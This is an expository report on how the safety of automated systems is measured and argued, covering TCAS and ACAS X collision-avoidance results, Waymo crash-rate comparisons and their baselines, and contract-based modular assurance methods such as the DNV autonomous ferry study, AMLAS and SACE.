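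The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, and the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed without TCAS on either aircraft, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed and the Boeing would have stayed level above it. In risk-ratio terms, this was most likely an induced collision, caused by combining two sources of orders that would each have worked alone.

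The German investigators found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the aviation system had not integrated TCAS properly. Seventeen months before the accident, two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller against its TCAS advisory. So thousands of aircraft were already flying with TCAS while it was known to be unclear whether pilots should obey it or the controller.

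ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to tell pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller. Engineers also corrected the logic in version 7.1. The version in use in 2002 could reverse an advisory, but not reliably when both aircraft were moving the same way at nearly the same height. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) examined the upgrade using the American encounter model. European rules required version 7.1 by the end of 2015, thirteen years after the accident.

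Another idea was to show advisories on the controller's screen. QinetiQ's *Report on RA Downlink Contingency Tree Study* (2007) describes a software tool for working out whether this would reduce collisions further. The tool can evaluate the benefit only if users supply accurate probabilities for the events in it, such as a controller misreading the screen, and these probabilities are hard to get.

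### ACAS X and a moving baseline

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of collision but that its logic is difficult to modify. In ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, engineers replaced most of the hand-written rules with a calculation. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to alerts and changes of advice. A computer works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results in a large table. Needless alerts count against the system, much as false stops counted against the bus supervisor.

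The European validation compared ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, with TCAS 7.1 instead of with no system. That is the right baseline for an airline choosing between the two, but the resulting ratio measures only the improvement over TCAS. If TCAS leaves 10% of the near-collisions that would happen with no system, and ACAS Xa has 20% fewer than TCAS, then ACAS Xa leaves 8%. Someone who reads "20% fewer" as a reduction from unprotected flight would greatly underrate ACAS Xa.

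### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

City traffic has no accepted encounter model, but Waymo has a large fleet and publishes how far it drives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, used these distances in an independent comparison with human drivers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers all of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, about 50 million in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares them with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas, excluding motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use.

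Waymo's cars were in 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The reduction in injury crashes was 81% (interval 68% to 89%). In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of the other vehicle twice, while other vehicles ran into them 13 times.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles in five areas:

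| Crash outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. If the human figures are exact and chance is the only source of error, the 95% intervals for the reductions are roughly 79% to 85% for crashes with any injury, 77% to 85% for crashes with airbag deployment and 85% to 99% for crashes with serious injury. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the newest of which, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. From that paper, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

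The improvement varies widely by type of crash. In the figures to June 2026, Waymo's taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. These now make up almost half of the taxis' injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle hits the taxi, so better taxi software can prevent only some.

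A separate comparison by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used liability claims instead of police reports. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. This is strong evidence that the reductions are not due only to the number of old cars on the road.

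### Which crashes count?

An operator of driverless cars had to report almost any contact until the federal rules changed in June 2025, while people often drive away from a scraped bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. Their judgement has a large effect:

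| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on public roads, however minor | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Certainly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Certainly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The comparison in the first row is unfair to Waymo because the human figure leaves out most minor contacts. The researchers chose the more cautious of the other two. They found that police were involved in 68% of the incidents they judged reportable and 16% of those they didn't, which suggests that their judgement was reasonable but far from exact. Crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag require less such judgement, and they also show a large reduction.

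Crash rates from different sources are not always comparable. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so Waymo warns against comparing its crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile. That comparison would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an older comparison with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, gives rates from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles for its various groups. These rates are so much higher than the police-reported ones that mixing the two would not be useful.

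Another difficulty is that the reports come from the operators. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to judge from the descriptions in the federal reports which vehicle had struck the other. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Jang concludes that the model's answers reflected the operators' framing. Human readers may be less influenced by that framing, but they work from the same texts.

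Jang's own result uses the contact data instead. In rear-end crashes severe enough to count, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human-driven vehicles the two numbers are equal. The automated vehicles' ratio agrees well with the IIHS researchers' count, in which they struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. Jang's result covers all operators, although most of the cars were Waymo's. It describes only the mix of crashes, because the other companies do not publish the mileage Jang would need to calculate a crash rate.

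### Which human drivers are the baseline?

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark in two ways. It adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Without the first adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The choice of area matters more. Here are the human injury crash rates per million miles in the two comparisons:

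| City | Waymo's benchmark | Same, without the addition for unreported crashes | IIHS researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two groups' benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. The IIHS researchers covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, where streets are crowded. The years also differ, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

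This probably explains much of why the independent comparison found a smaller reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, only 35% for all crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the figure may instead reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. The local benchmark is better for judging Waymo's cars, since they should be compared with people driving on the same streets. But with the benchmark for the wider area and the same addition for unreported crashes, Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. Both reductions are large, but Waymo's injury rate would be more than a third of the human rate with the wider benchmark and a tenth with the local one.

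Another objection is that human drivers are a poor standard. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline. The human figures include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues themselves say that beating this average does not make a system "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right baseline for measuring how its cars change current road safety. It also compares its software in simulation with an attentive, unimpaired driver, but nobody knows how many real miles such drivers cover, so there is no crash rate for them. Waymo is right that comparison with the average can answer its question, but a city that could cut drunk driving more cheaply by other means would still want the comparison with attentive, unimpaired drivers.

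In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers counted, the Waymo car was empty, so it had no occupants who could be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between the crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. As a rough estimate, the reduction in the injury rate would fall from 81% to about 61% if the empty cars had carried passengers, their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, and all crashes of unknown severity were counted as injury crashes.

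Waymo answers that its figures cover injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. The airbag figures show the same 82% reduction as the injury figures, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction. A robotaxi driving to its next customer with nobody on board also really does expose fewer people to danger.

### Are there enough deaths to judge?

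Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the IIHS researchers studied. Human drivers in those areas would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so they would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

By June 2026, the number of fatal crashes expected at the human rate over Waymo's mileage had risen to about six. If Waymo's cars had half that rate, there would be only a one-in-five chance of showing it, because they would need to have at most one fatal crash for the result to be clearly below six. Waymo says its mileage is too small to judge fatal crashes separately, so it includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse. That category is the best evidence available and is encouraging, but it contains only about three Waymo crashes. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers.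 The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People had caused all of these crashes, so they don't include any new kinds of fatal crash that software might cause.

Comparisons of single cities are also unreliable when there are few crashes. In Austin, the IIHS researchers had only two crashes to count, over the service's first half a million miles, and found a crash rate 3% above the human one. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it, so the data couldn't show whether the service was safer than human drivers. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

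### What a fleet's crash rate leaves out

These comparisons clearly show that, in these cities, a mile in a Waymo car involves fewer crashes than a mile with a human driver. They do not measure whether the city as a whole becomes safer. Crash figures do not count, for example, a patient who waits longer because stationary taxis block an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

The number of miles driven may change too. A Waymo mile has about 18% of the injury crashes of a human mile, so total injury crashes go up if fewer than 18% of Waymo's miles replace miles that somebody would otherwise have driven, however small the service is. Waymo's figures therefore don't support its claim that the service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. A share below 18% would be unusually low for a taxi service, so a net benefit is likely.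 Still, trips that people would have made by bus and drives without a passenger both lower the share, and neither IIHS nor Waymo has measured it.

### Why these two cases were measurable

TCAS and Waymo have several things in common that made a comparison possible:

| What the comparison needs | Aircraft with TCAS | Waymo's cars | Streets with many owners' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known mechanism | A worldwide standard | One company's system, though its software changes | Different systems that change at different times |
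| A steady baseline | Flights simulated without TCAS | Millions of human drivers nearby | Traffic that already includes other automated vehicles |
| Events more common than deaths | Near-collisions | Injuries and deployed airbags | No agreed event for the whole |
| Records of exposure | Air traffic radar | Mileage that the company publishes | Each owner's private records |

The most important difference between aviation and roads may be the records. Radar tracks aircraft regardless of which airline owns them, so the people who built the encounter models did not have to ask each airline for its flight data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that driverless car companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Without the mileage, nobody can tell how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash. IIHS also considers current data collection inadequate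 for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

Aviation also has a rule that protects its baseline. Under international guidance, planners of air traffic services should disregard the collision avoidance equipment on board aircraft. If controllers let aircraft fly closer together because they had TCAS, part of its safety benefit would be lost in exchange for extra capacity, just as the supervised buses lost part of theirs by following more closely. City traffic has no such rule, and a rule against driving closer because of better brakes would be very hard to enforce.

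Near-collisions can stand in for collisions as a measure of risk only if the two rise and fall together. This is plausible for aircraft, because both depend on how closely two flight paths cross, but less certain for road traffic, because the mix of crashes changes with the driver. Waymo's injury crashes are now largely rear-end collisions, which kill fewer people than high-speed crashes at junctions, so its deaths may well fall further than its injuries. Another automated driving system could shift the mix toward deadlier crashes.

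### Field trials of cooperating vehicles

Neither case measures the effect of AI-based machines with different owners working together on the street. No field trial of cooperating vehicles, robots or drones appears to have shown a change in accidents across the whole system. A large early trial began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2012, with about 2,800 cars, lorries and buses that broadcast their position and speed to one another and warned their drivers of danger. It showed that equipment from different makers could communicate in ordinary traffic. NHTSA later estimated that two types of these warnings could save up to 1,083 lives a year across the United States, but it based this on models of crashes and drivers, not on a measured drop in crashes in Ann Arbor.

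A trial of that size could hardly have counted them. Suppose 3,000 equipped cars each drive 10,000 miles a year and have four police-reported crashes per million miles, close to the human rate that the IIHS researchers found. Together they would have 120 crashes a year. If equipped cars are 3% of the traffic, the other vehicle would also be equipped in only about four of those crashes, and communication between the two vehicles could have prevented only those four. Even if the technology prevented half of them, a fall from four to two would be hard to distinguish from chance.

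The share of encounters in which both vehicles are equipped to cooperate grows with the square of the share of equipped vehicles. It is about one in a thousand when 3% of vehicles are equipped, and one in four when 50% are. A trial therefore has to equip a large part of the traffic in a small area, such as a port, a mine or a few junctions, rather than spread the same number of vehicles across a city. It also has to count events that are more frequent than crashes, such as close approaches between vehicles. Cameras at the junctions could record every close approach, whoever owned the vehicles, while the operators switched the cooperation on and off in randomly chosen weeks. If there were 2,000 close approaches in the weeks without cooperation and 1,600 in the same number of weeks with it, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the difference.

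## Can the safety argument be divided among independent owners?

A company that wants to run driverless buses next year can't wait for a trial of the whole street, so its safety case has to rely largely on argument. The company can write the part about its own buses, but only the other owners know enough to write about the signals, the ambulances and the rival's robotaxis. Each owner could argue for its own system, and somebody could then fit the arguments together. Contract-based design, a method from computer science, has rules for doing this.

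### Contracts and links

A contract in this sense is a technical specification and needn't have any legal force. It consists of a guarantee, which is something an owner promises that a system will do, and the assumptions on which the promise depends. For example, the city might promise that its signals transmit each change at least five seconds ahead, on the assumption that they have mains power. To show that a system meets its contract, its engineers have to show that the guarantee holds whenever all the assumptions do:

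A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ ⇒ G

Each link between two systems has its own argument. Suppose the bus company assumes that its buses receive at least four seconds' notice of a signal change (A). The city guarantees five seconds' notice (G′), which implies A, so the link G′ ⇒ A is valid. The city's assumption about mains power also needs a link to a guarantee from the grid operator. If every system meets its contract and every link is valid, the guarantee for the whole follows logically.

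McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, turn this into a modular assurance case, with one module for each contract and one for each link. This lets an expert on signals write about signals without knowing how a bus brakes. If the city installs new signals that give six seconds' notice, engineers have to recheck the city's module and the link, but not the bus company's module.

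McGeorge and Glomsrud stress that the theory gives no insight into how a system behaves. Experts in each field still have to find the right assumptions and produce the evidence. The theory ensures only that the conclusion follows if they have done both.

### DNV's autonomous ferry

DNV tried the method on milliAmpere 2, a pilot passenger ferry owned by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. According to DNV's *Autonomous urban mobility*, the ferry is part of a larger system with docks, a communication network and a remote support centre. It crosses on a fixed path and avoids other boats by changing its speed.

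*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that the team first tried to write a single assurance case for the ferry's safe navigation, using a software tool that traces confidence from each piece of evidence up to the top claim. They gave up because the argument needed too many nodes and dependencies. Responsibility was also spread over several parties, who might not be willing to share all the details with one another. The paper gives no count of nodes or hours, so this is one team's experience rather than a measurement. Still, a single argument is certainly unworkable for a city's traffic if it is unworkable for one ferry on a fixed path.

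The team then broke the problem into contracts. In simplified form, they are:

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at this location | Data on the position and movement of obstacles and of the ferry |
| Motion planning | Somebody has set a valid route and safe distance; the data are accurate enough; the positioning system carries out its orders | The next target keeps the ferry in a safe state |
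| Dynamic positioning | It receives a target | It brings the ferry to the target |
| Organisation deploying the ferry | None listed | The route and safe distance are valid |
| Ferry as a whole | Assumptions about the surroundings | The ferry keeps a minimum distance from obstacles |

The positioning system has many parts, including the power supply and the thrusters, but it was already assured and had a good record. The team could therefore treat it as a single block and concentrate on the autonomous navigation, where they saw the greatest uncertainty.

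For each contract, analysts ask whether the guarantee could fail even when all the assumptions are true. For each link, they ask whether the guarantee at one end could be true while the assumption at the other end is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ferry has to stay 20 metres away from other boats. The planner's developers assume that the reported positions of boats are within 3 metres of the truth and that the ferry ends up within 1 metre of its target, so they program the planner to keep the ferry 24 metres away.

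The planner's guarantee can fail even when every assumption is true. If one boat stops on the ferry's path and another approaches from behind, the ferry may be unable to stay 24 metres from both at any speed. The developers then need either an extra assumption about traffic or a ferry that can leave its path.

The link to situational awareness can fail too. The sensor supplier might promise 3-metre accuracy only for boats over 5 metres long, while the planner's developers assume it for everything afloat. If the sensors then report a kayak 8 metres from its true position, the supplier has kept its promise but the developers' assumption is false. The supplier could improve the sensors, or the planner could keep the ferry 29 metres away from everything, which would make it spend more time waiting. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect the parties to negotiate over gaps like this, and consider that key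 to managing the risks of complex systems.

The contracts are also circular, because the planner's guarantee depends on the positioning system following commands, and the positioning system's guarantee depends on receiving commands from the planner. Engineers can resolve this circularity by reasoning forward in time. If the ferry starts in a safe state, and each part works correctly whenever the other did so a moment earlier, both will keep working correctly. But someone must establish the starting state and the timing, and the published outline of the contracts contains neither.

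So far, the work on the ferry mainly shows how to write the contracts. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, derived them with a hazard analysis based partly on STPA. They left the assumptions for the ferry as a whole to later rounds and did not show the steps for checking links. Their contracts require data "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" but give no figure. They planned to test the planner in simulation but had yet to work out how to derive the tests from the contract, how to judge the results and how realistic the simulator must be. In an earlier study of an autonomous passenger ferry, Smogeli and co-authors wrote contracts in the language of Z3, a program that proves logical statements automatically. Z3 can confirm that a link follows from what the engineers wrote down, but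 not that the sensors are accurate to 3 metres.

The 2025 paper adds the two questions and a way to organise the whole assessment around them. It contains no completed module, test result or estimate of collision risk, so it doesn't show that the modular case succeeds where the single one failed. The ferry is also an easier example than a street, because whoever buys its components can reject a supplier that refuses to negotiate, while the bus company can't reject the rival's robotaxis.

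### AMLAS and SACE

Researchers at the University of York have written more detailed instructions for what such arguments should contain. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers a whole autonomous system, and Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers its learned components. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe the eight phases of SACE, which engineers repeat as the design changes. For the driverless bus, they might raise these points:

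| Phase | Example for the bus |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Which streets, and in what weather? |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | A child steps out from behind a parked van |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The bus slows down beside parked vans and gives way to ambulances |
| 4. Safety requirements | It can always stop within the distance it can see |
| 5. Design | Which part of this is the camera software's job? |
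| 6. Hazardous failures | What happens if that software misses the child? |
| 7. Operation outside the context | What does the bus do in unexpected fog, with no driver to take over? |
| 8. Verification | Do tests and simulations show that the bus meets the requirements? |

In the design phase, engineers use AMLAS for the learned parts and conventional methods for the rest. AMLAS has six stages. Engineers define the component's role, make its safety requirements measurable, and check that the data are suitable. They then train the model, test it on fresh data, and check that it still works on the vehicle's hardware. York provides a template for part of the argument at every stage of both methods, which the engineers fill in with their results.

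Making requirements measurable is harder than it sounds. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the requirement that a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing identifies the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. A neural network draws boxes around what it finds, so one measurable version is that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If that smallest box is 100 pixels high, the network's box may be at most 110. A network that draws no boxes would meet this requirement, so developers also need a limit on how many pedestrians the network may miss.

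The two arguments join at the top claim of AMLAS, which is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Engineers can use this claim to support the SACE argument for the whole bus. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the allocated requirements are the right ones and leaves the whole system's safety case to justify them, so the two arguments fit together much like a guarantee and an assumption. If the bus goes so fast that it needs 70 metres to stop, it can still hit somebody even if the AMLAS argument about 50 metres is correct.

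Engineers have used AMLAS more than SACE. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, and nobody who developed AMLAS took part in the work. McDermid and colleagues also report uses in healthcare and in detecting wildfires from satellites. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws on SACE for trains that are still at the concept stage. York published a new version of SACE in July 2026. These examples show that engineers outside York can follow the methods, but not whether doing so makes accidents rarer.

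Both methods also rely on a team that sets requirements for the whole system and passes them down. The bus company can do this with its camera supplier, but it has no authority to set requirements for a competitor's cars. AMLAS and SACE can therefore help an owner justify its own contract, but somebody else has to make different owners' contracts fit together.

### Should the argument rely on the learned part at all?

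A guarantee about pedestrians can be no stronger than the evidence that the camera software detects them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that such evidence can be strong enough where the risks are high. Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, so engineers of critical conventional systems also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for learned components.

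Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the learned part with guards, which are simpler systems like the bus supervisor, some of them built and assured by conventional means. The guards should differ from one another and form several layers, so that one catches what another misses. The argument for the whole system can then be strong even if it assumes little about the learned part. They call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks confidence in the learned part itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards, and they see a continuum between the two.

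This works very well for a slow delivery robot in a port. If it moves at 1 metre per second and a switch in its bumper cuts the motor within a tenth of a second, it travels only 10 centimetres between touching somebody and starting to slow down. The switch doesn't have to recognise anything. A bus at 14 metres per second has to brake long before it touches anybody, so its guard has to recognise a pedestrian at a distance, which usually requires machine learning again. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in such guards, such as different kinds of detectors, very narrow operating conditions, and simpler guards for the guards.

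Guards would also make the argument easier to divide among owners. The maker of the delivery robot can prove to the port that the motor stops on contact without revealing its neural network or training data.

Other experts see drawbacks to conventional guards. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of engineers and researchers at Dagstuhl in Germany. Participants thought that these guards were a way to gain confidence, especially in aviation, but that they took away much of the learned part's ability to handle new situations. Engineers also have to decide which system takes priority when the guard and the learned part conflict, and they should not claim that two layers are diverse without proving that they are different enough.

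A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. Bloomfield and Rushby class a failed train that comes to a halt as a safe failure. But a robotaxi that halts in front of a fire engine is not safe, even if its guard worked exactly as its maker promised. Whether stopping is safe depends on who else needs the road, so a guard's contract must also include assumptions about that.

### Hazards that no contract covers

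A written contract might have helped the rental company whose cars got stuck on the ferries, but only if somebody had thought to include the assumption that the car is not on a ship. Contracts make stated assumptions easier to check but don't reveal missing ones. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge in a footnote that engineers need strong knowledge of a system to be confident that its list of assumptions is complete, and that this knowledge emerges only from fully assuring the system. In their 2024 paper, they credit the method from the ferry study with ensuring that contracts are complete, including emergent behaviour. That is too optimistic, because the ferry study itself left assumptions to be found later.

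The question about links could have helped in San Francisco, where stranded robotaxis waited for answers from remote assistants. Suppose each car's contract assumes an answer within 30 seconds, and the assistance centre guarantees one as long as no more than 40 requests arrive per minute. If a power cut produces 50 requests a minute, the centre can answer late without breaking its guarantee, which makes the cars' assumption false. An analyst who compared the two contracts would notice that somebody has to guarantee the limit of 40. No single car can do that, so the company that runs the fleet must.

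In the ambulance example, it is unclear even who owns the missing guarantee. A health service that promises to arrive within eight minutes assumes that the streets are passable, but robotaxi companies may not have promised to keep them clear. McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss robotaxis that obstruct emergency services and conclude that each robotaxi must guarantee that it will respect limits set by the city's transport system, such as staying out of emergency lanes. This is a sensible contract, but the method gives nobody the power to impose it, and a company in a collaborative system of systems can refuse it.

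Sometimes the hazard depends on a total that no single owner controls. In the earlier example, 60 car chargers overloaded a 400-kilowatt transformer even though each stayed within its own limit. To keep the total safe with fixed contracts, every charger would have to stay below about 6.7 kilowatts instead of 11. Each car would then take 65% longer to charge, even though on most evenings only ten cars charge at once and the transformer has plenty of spare capacity. The owners could avoid this by letting the limits change with the load, but the chargers would then have to exchange and check guarantees while they operate.

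Hazards can also be missed when different specialists review the same system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the American defence department, describes a robot that passes two separate reviews. The security team looks for familiar software weaknesses, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers that somebody could put up a pattern designed to mislead the robot's vision and make it move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument covering safety, security and performance, which would make this hazard easier to catch. But the DNV team found a single argument impracticable for one ferry. A reasonable compromise is to keep the modules separate and have a few people look for hazards across all of them.

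### When owners keep their evidence private

A modular case lets an owner publish a contract and keep the evidence for it private. This makes cooperation easier, but the other owners can't check that the contract holds. The Dagstuhl seminar noted that companies tend to treat their training data as a competitive advantage, which makes their models harder to evaluate.

DNV's *The Role of Simulation in the Assurance of Complex and Automated Systems* recommends secure platforms that protect each party's intellectual property while they work together. On such a platform, the bus company and its rival could run their software in the same simulated street without reading each other's code. They might find that their vehicles block each other at a junction, but they would not discover an error in a map that both companies and the simulator share.

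An independent assessor could also inspect the private evidence and report only whether it supports the contract. This would solve most of the secrecy problem, but a common cause of failure, such as a shared map supplier, may be visible only to someone who compares two companies' files. Both owners would have to agree to let at least one assessor see both sets.

### How strong is an argument?

Even with full access, assessors have no agreed way to measure the strength of an argument. The ferry's contracts contain seven guarantees and at least five links. If an assessor were 99% sure of each of these twelve items, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 12%. To be 99% sure of all twelve, whether or not the errors are independent, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9% sure of each. Hardly anybody can tell whether an expert's judgement warrants 99% or 99.9% confidence,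 and a city's contracts would have far more than twelve items.

McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore don't put probabilities on the steps of an argument. They want assessors to judge directly whether each module is objective, meaning that its makers have guarded against bias and conflicts of interest, and whether it contains enough relevant evidence. They add that confidence could be traced with a three-valued logic. They also avoid safety integrity levels, because technology changes too fast for past experience to show how much rigour is enough. That is an honest response to the lack of good numbers, but competent assessors who disagree about a module then have no agreed way to settle it.

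McDermid and colleagues admit that their York methods are also imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs. In practice, people mostly judge the evidence in safety cases qualitatively, according to an earlier review summarised in *Security Assurance Cases* (2020). For a single product, a regulator can at least apply its own standard consistently. But when each owner has a different assessor, a module that one assessor calls "well supported" may be weaker than the owner of the next system needs.

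### Do assurance cases find faults?

Critics also question the assurance case format. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists several long-standing complaints, including a lack of guidance on building good arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty. The most serious is confirmation bias, meaning that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice mainly the evidence that supports their argument.

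Reviewers are supposed to correct this, but they may fail. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that a case can run to hundreds of pages, and that reviewers who have to search it for the argument may comment mainly on the presentation and hardly examine the reasoning. Authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Software offers limited help because most tools check an argument's structure much better than its content, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). Dividing a case into modules should help by making each piece shorter, but it also makes it easier to approve every piece without understanding the whole.

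*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports on interviews with people who write and review assurance cases. Only about a quarter described reviews in which somebody checks the argument step by step to see whether the supporting claims justify the conclusion. Many used checklists, often based on standards. One interviewee, whose company had produced safety cases for each release of its product, described about a dozen problems that were hard to fix. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a company can write safety cases regularly and still have serious problems.

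Interviews can't establish how often assurance cases reveal faults or hide them. To measure this, researchers would need to plant faults in a system, give some reviewers an assurance case and others the same evidence in ordinary reports, and count how many faults each group finds. Without such a comparison, both the complaints about bias and superficial reviews and the belief that structured arguments make people think harder remain plausible.

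Supporters have a practical reply to the charge of bias. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. For the bus doors, "ice could block both sensors" is a defeater. The engineers must then show that ice can't do this, or change the design or the argument. They can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that outside review is a good defence against bias but say it usually comes late, whereas engineers can look for defeaters from the start.

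Other supporters argue that autonomous systems need assurance cases more than conventional products do. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls assurance cases "the most suitable method" for formalising the arguments and evidence about increasingly autonomous systems. This opinion is informed, and it is sensible for systems that no fixed list of tests can cover. But it concerns how to organise evidence, and a well-organised case can still rest on weak evidence.

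The search for defeaters is probably the best of these remedies, because it rewards people for finding problems. But according to the interview study, engineers have no criterion for when the search is complete. In a conventional failure analysis, they can stop once they have gone through every component, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an argument could be wrong. In a city with many owners, some of the facts that would defeat the argument are in other companies' files.

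## Can systems exchange safety guarantees while they operate?

A farmer may hitch a baler to a tractor that came on the market years after the baler's engineers finished their safety case. The maker can write the baler's contract at design time, but can't compare it with the contract of a tractor that doesn't exist yet.

One solution is to approve particular pairs of machines. According to *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015), automated baling products at the time worked only with fixed pairs that the machines' makers had analysed together. But thirty tractor models and twenty balers make 600 pairs, and adding one of ten add-on sensors to each pair makes 6,000 combinations.

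The other solution is to assume the worst about every tractor. If the slowest tractor takes two seconds to carry out a stop command, the baler's maker has to limit the speed as if they all did. This is safe, but most farmers then work more slowly than their own tractor requires. The machines could avoid this loss if they exchanged safety guarantees when connected.

### Conditional Safety Certificates

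A Conditional Safety Certificate, or ConSert, is a set of contracts for one system, written so that a computer can evaluate them. It contains several versions of a guarantee, from strong to weak, each with its own conditions. Some conditions, called demands, are guarantees that another system has to give. Others, called runtime evidence, are facts that can be established only during operation, such as whether a sensor is working. A ConSert combines conditions with "and" and "or", so a strong guarantee might require one demand and either of two pieces of evidence.

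Safety engineers derive these formulas from the assurance case, and independent experts or an authorised body check the argument behind every version before the product goes on sale. The computer in the machine only evaluates the formulas and can't generate new safety arguments.

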